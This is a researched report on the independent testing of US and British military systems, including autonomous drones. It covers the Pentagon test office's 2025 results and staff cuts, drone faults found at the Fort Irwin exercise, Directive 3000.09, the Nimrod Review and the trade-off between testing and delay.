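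Commanders also need to learn a drone's specific weaknesses from these tests, because they can't plan around them if they hear only that it "passed". For example, a commander who knows that a drone's radio link fails behind ridges can put a relay on the hilltop. However, the most useful details are often classified.

In fiscal 2025, the office published 43 reports, including 28 evaluations of particular systems. It judged whether systems were effective (able to carry out their missions), suitable (reliable, safe and practical for ordinary crews) and survivable (able to withstand attack, including cyber attack).

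| Judgement | Systems judged in fiscal 2025 | Met in full | Share over the previous nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 11 | 4 (36%) | 53% |
| Suitable | 13 | 3 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivable | 12 | 6 (50%) | 30% |

These figures are weak evidence that weapons are getting worse. If the true share of effective systems were still 53%, the chance of four or fewer passes out of 11 would be about one in five. For suitability, the chance of three or fewer passes out of 13 is about 6%. The mix of systems also changes from year to year, and few of them are autonomous.

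More worryingly, in 10 of the 28 evaluations the office had too little data for at least one of the judgements it wanted to make. This happened in early tests and with systems that the services were fielding early, as they are likely to do with newer autonomous weapons.

The public may now see less of this work. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the testing office's website by 31 July 2026. The members of Congress who signed the letter suspected an attempt to avoid disclosure. They noted that the law requires an unclassified version and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to restore the reports. There may be a more ordinary explanation, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have given one.

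### Staff cuts at the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and stop any work that the law didn't require or that others already did. His memo said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

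GAO, the congressional audit office, examined the results between January and June 2026 and published GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) on 30 June. Press accounts differ partly because they count different things. The letter from the Office of Senator Warren, which cites GAO's briefing page by page, and Military Times (2026) agree on the main figures:

| | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
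| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30, rising to 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per authorised post | 2.1 | 3.8, with 45 posts |

Only 106 of the original 126 posts were filled. The cut was 76% measured by posts, but if the office filled all 45 later posts, it lost about 58% of its civilian staff. Breaking Defense reported 173 programmes before the removals, but the office's annual report gives 173 as the total on 30 September 2025, after the removals.

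Of the 92 programmes that came off the list, some had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight. The shorter list therefore doesn't mean that 92 programmes lost their oversight because of the cuts. But if the list had stayed at 265, there would have been almost six programmes for each of the 45 posts.

Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. A tester who doesn't understand jamming may accept a poor explanation for why an autonomous drone lost its way.

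The order also ended the office's support from outside analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. For about two months, the action officers had trouble getting that data while they were taking over their former colleagues' programmes. They also lost some of their secure rooms for reading classified files. The office lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly equal to a two-star general, so a junior official may now have to tell a general that a test isn't good enough.

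The action officers warned GAO of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Their own office had shrunk, so they may have been inclined to expect the worst, but they also know better than anyone which tests they no longer have time to watch. Military Times notes that GAO didn't identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed. Auditors would find it difficult to identify one, because an undocumented fault isn't in the files they read.

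The Pentagon gave GAO technical comments on a draft, which GAO used, but didn't immediately answer Breaking Defense's questions about the published report. Carroll Quade, performing the director's duties, wrote in the annual report that the office had "maintained its objectivity and independence". By June, the office was analysing its workload because Congress had asked about it. It had already missed one deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing. The August letter asked Hegseth for the analysis behind the cuts, and no public reply appears to have followed.

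### Oversight of the middle tier

The office oversees few programs in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing route. In February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programs. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

The other 95 or so may still have been tested. The service buying the system may run a demonstration with its own testers, and many of the efforts may be too small to need the Pentagon's attention. The office chooses programmes for its list based on their cost, the level of interest from Congress or the Pentagon, and whether they provide a critical capability. The 15 could therefore account for a large share of the spending, though the published figures don't show this.

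Those 95 lack an evaluator who reports to Congress independently of the buyer. Action officers worried that the services could choose the middle tier to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. GAO made no formal recommendation, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes. Without that requirement, a short-staffed office can easily justify leaving them off the list.

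### What the office says about autonomous systems

Even with enough staff, the office would lack some of the equipment it needs to test autonomous systems. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the annual report, calls for permanent test areas with dedicated radio frequencies and recording instruments, where several uncrewed vehicles can operate together safely. Faults in how different companies' products work together are most likely to appear there.

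The chapter also recommends a "synthetic range", in which an autonomous system's real hardware or software runs in a simulated battle. Somebody would first have to check that the simulation resembles the real world. In fiscal 2025, the office rejected one test plan and one wider test strategy, in both cases because the programme hadn't set aside enough resources for this kind of check.

According to the chapter, the Pentagon needs testers who understand software integration and data analysis so that it can quantify the performance and risk of AI systems. The office planned to study which skills the testing workforce had lost in recent staff cuts. Its own reorganisation had eliminated two directorates, including one that dealt with emerging technologies, where some people with the relevant skills may have worked.

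The annual report's most useful proposal for tracing anomalies is for companies to build diagnostic tools into their software. If an autonomous boat recorded why it turned left, testers might not need 149 runs to reproduce the turn. However, the office can only encourage this unless a programme's contract requires it.

### Ten days at Fort Irwin

In July 2026, the US Army took new drones and command software to its training centre at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert, for an exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 6. The exercise had more than 9,700 participants, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*. For ten days they fought a mock war against a unit based at the centre, which played the enemy and could choose its own tactics. The main system on trial was Next Generation Command and Control, a prototype that combines more than 40 applications, according to Axios'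 *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

The Army called this an experiment, so no product could formally pass or fail. But as in an operational test, ordinary soldiers used the equipment in harsh conditions, and the division kept company staff out of the training area. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) is based on four days of reporting there. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة* relays a Wall Street Journal report.

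| What soldiers found | Likely kind of fault | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink satellite terminals overheated and passed less data | Hardware | Army generals, through Breaking Defense |
| Anduril's Bolt-M drone overheated if it stayed in the air too long | Hardware | A soldier and Anduril, through DefenseScoop |
| Drones lost their radio links behind ridges | Communications | Soldiers, through DefenseScoop |
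| A Theiss UAV Solutions drone needed a long battery charge, then ten more minutes to take off | Hardware or procedure | Wall Street Journal, through Sky News Arabia |
| A Teledyne drone had a 30-second lag and took up to ten minutes to assemble | Disputed | One soldier, through DefenseScoop |

None of these problems came from a trained model. According to Sky News Arabia, soldiers flew the drones only for limited periods and didn't make full use of their autonomy or AI tools. The exercise therefore tested the batteries and radios well but the AI poorly. If a drone has to land because it is hot, testers can't learn whether its software would have picked the right target an hour later.

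The soldiers also found problems that a company might not have thought to measure, even if it advertised its drone's range truthfully. One scout team exhausted itself trying to carry a drone, its case and 11 batteries to an observation post. The team went back to carrying two batteries, which cut the time it could fly the drone.

Keeping the companies away had a drawback. Teledyne's spokesperson called the reported lag "suspect" and said the firm had had very little time to train the operators. He may be right that operator error caused some of the trouble. But crews in a war may also have had little training, so an evaluator should record both the mistake and how much training the operators had received.

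The Army's test command described a sensible way to settle such disputes for the command software. When a soldier reports a fault, evaluators check the system's digital logs to find the cause. But the command concentrated on that software. Separate observers recorded the soldiers' lessons about matters such as overheating and passed them to senior leaders in briefings. That route is longer, and notes can lose more detail than logs. The scouts' squadron held its final formation less than a week after its commander spoke to reporters, so the people who remembered the faults were about to disperse. The Army said it would still use their lessons.

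Soldiers cooled overheating Starlink terminals with wet T-shirts. In Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026), Brigadier General Shane Taylor argued for trying simple remedies like this before paying four times as much for military equipment. That makes sense for a terminal beside a vehicle stocked with ice, but a team already leaving its batteries behind can't also carry ice up a hill. Even with a workaround, the Army should record how often the terminals overheat.

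Anduril acknowledged the Bolt-M's overheating and said it was speeding up changes to the hardware, software and operating procedures. The company gave no date or test result that outsiders could use to check the fix.

Senior leaders declared the exercise a success on the day it ended and said they would send parts of the command system to more units. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that other parts might not move forward. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reports that the next unit in line was I Corps, which focuses on Asia and the Pacific. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, the division's commander described the system more modestly as "functional but not optimized".

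The leaders had nearly a year of earlier trials to draw on as well as the ten days. But DefenseScoop reported on 11 August that the test command was still working on its results. An evaluation completed after such a decision can still help improve the system, but it will have less influence on whether other soldiers get it.

### US rules for autonomous weapons

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several of its duties bear on anomalies:

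- Realistic testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
- The weapon must be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures".
- If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing.
- If the way it operates changes, for instance through machine learning, it must go through testing again to show that it has kept its safety features.

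Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

The last duty in the list is the most important for a company that updates its software every week. Engineers usually meet it with a regression test, which repeats old tests on the new version. For example, they might replay 200 typical recorded situations through an armed boat's retrained model. If the retraining has introduced a fault that affects 1% of situations, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will reveal it. If the fault affects 0.1% of situations, the chance is only 18%. The directive doesn't set the number of situations, so a company could claim to comply after either a small test or a thorough one.

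The directive also covers only some of the systems in trials. It excludes unarmed vehicles such as Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone whose propeller can still injure people. It was written mainly for weapons, but much military AI is software that helps people choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the duty to retest might apply to a change in how an AI agent ranks targets, even if no drone or missile had changed.

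According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. An article on Just Security, a legal website, argues that the directive needs clearer definitions but not a complete rewrite. Clarifying the definitions alone would at least spare companies from learning a new set of rules in the middle of their test programmes.

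In December 2024, the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, alongside its general instruction on operational testing. The instruction sets firmer requirements on anomalies than the manual, such as keeping a record of every departure from the test plan. A February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing of AI, but it is advisory, so programmes need not follow it.

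These documents may soon change, because DOT&E promised in the annual report to "reexamine and overhaul" the Pentagon's testing policies and manuals. An overhaul could close some of the gaps in the rules on changed software, or it could remove duties to save time. Meanwhile, a programme manager should write the important duties into the contract, which binds the company even if the manual changes.

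### The Nimrod Review and Britain's AI rules

Britain built its system of independent military safety regulation after an accident that did not involve AI. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a crewed surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot pipe.

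The ministry already had a safety case for the Nimrod, an assurance case meant to identify this kind of danger. BAE Systems had prepared it for the ministry's project team, with QinetiQ as the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified without making this clear to its customer. He also found that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

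The Nimrod nominally had an independent check, but it failed because the adviser did not read the relevant documents. The same could happen at the US operational test office if an action officer responsible for too many programmes approves a test plan after a quick look.

In 2010, the UK Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority. It regulates military flying, including drones and many of contractors' test flights of military aircraft. It requires people to report near misses as well as accidents. Named officers, known as duty holders, answer personally for risks to life, so a manager who wants to keep flying can't easily pass the decision to a committee.

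The authority can refuse the approvals that an aircraft needs to fly, which the US operational test office can't do. But its parent body, the Defence Safety Authority, is part of the ministry and withdrew its warning about Ajax after three days. Britain also has no close equivalent of the US office, which must report to Congress. British regulators are therefore better placed than the US office to stop a dangerous flight, but the US office is better placed to tell lawmakers when a weapon is safe but doesn't work.

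Britain's main rules for military AI are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), a policy that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 and doesn't appear to have replaced. It covers AI systems from planning and development through to use. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for the proper use of AI. The policy also sets requirements for project teams based on five ethical principles, including reliability.

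Like the US directive, the British policy mostly describes responsibilities and processes. It doesn't specify, for example, how many runs without error an autonomous boat needs after a wrong turn. That is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from office software to weapons, but it leaves the difficult decisions to the people who write each test plan.

### Does independent testing delay useful weapons?

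Critics of government testing say it keeps useful weapons from soldiers who need them. Defenders reply that a fault causes a longer delay if soldiers find it after delivery. Either side can be right, depending on how likely a serious fault is and how long the test takes.

Suppose a company can repair a serious fault in three months if testers find it before delivery, but the army has to ground the whole fleet for a year if soldiers find it afterwards. The table shows the average delay, assuming the test always finds the fault.

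| Chance of a serious fault | No independent test | Three-month test | One-month test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 3.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 3.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.5 months | 2.5 months |

The three-month test saves time if the chance of a serious fault is above one in three, and a one-month test saves time if it is above one in nine. If the three-month test finds the fault only half the time, the chance of a fault must be above two in three for the test to save time.

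The operational test office's record suggests that serious problems are common. In fiscal 2025, it judged seven of 11 systems not fully effective and 10 of 13 not fully suitable. Not every shortfall would ground a fleet, and the office oversees the most ambitious programmes, so these figures can't go into the table unadjusted. But they make it hard to argue that testing mostly confirms what people already knew.

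People also tend to blame testing for delays caused by the faults it finds. In 2011, Pentagon officials reviewed dozens of late programmes and concluded that testing itself was seldom the main cause of delay, but that problems found in testing often were. The test office took part in that review and so wasn't a neutral judge, but a drone fault that takes a company six months to repair would take that long whoever found it.

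The critics have a stronger case when government testers arrive late. If the government starts testing only after the company has finished the design, it repeats work and finds faults when they are most expensive to fix. According to the Office of Senator Warren, GAO found in December 2025 that most of the Pentagon's policies didn't reflect the practice of involving testers early. The test office now wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

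Combining the tests could shorten testing from three months to one. It would also make the government more dependent on data that the company collected, so government testers would need to attend the company's trials and have the raw logs.

That work requires staff. The office approved 87 test plans and 28 wider test strategies in fiscal 2025, and an official responsible for twice as many programmes can't attend as many early trials or approve plans as quickly. The cuts were meant to prevent delays, but they will cause some if companies are left waiting for approvals.
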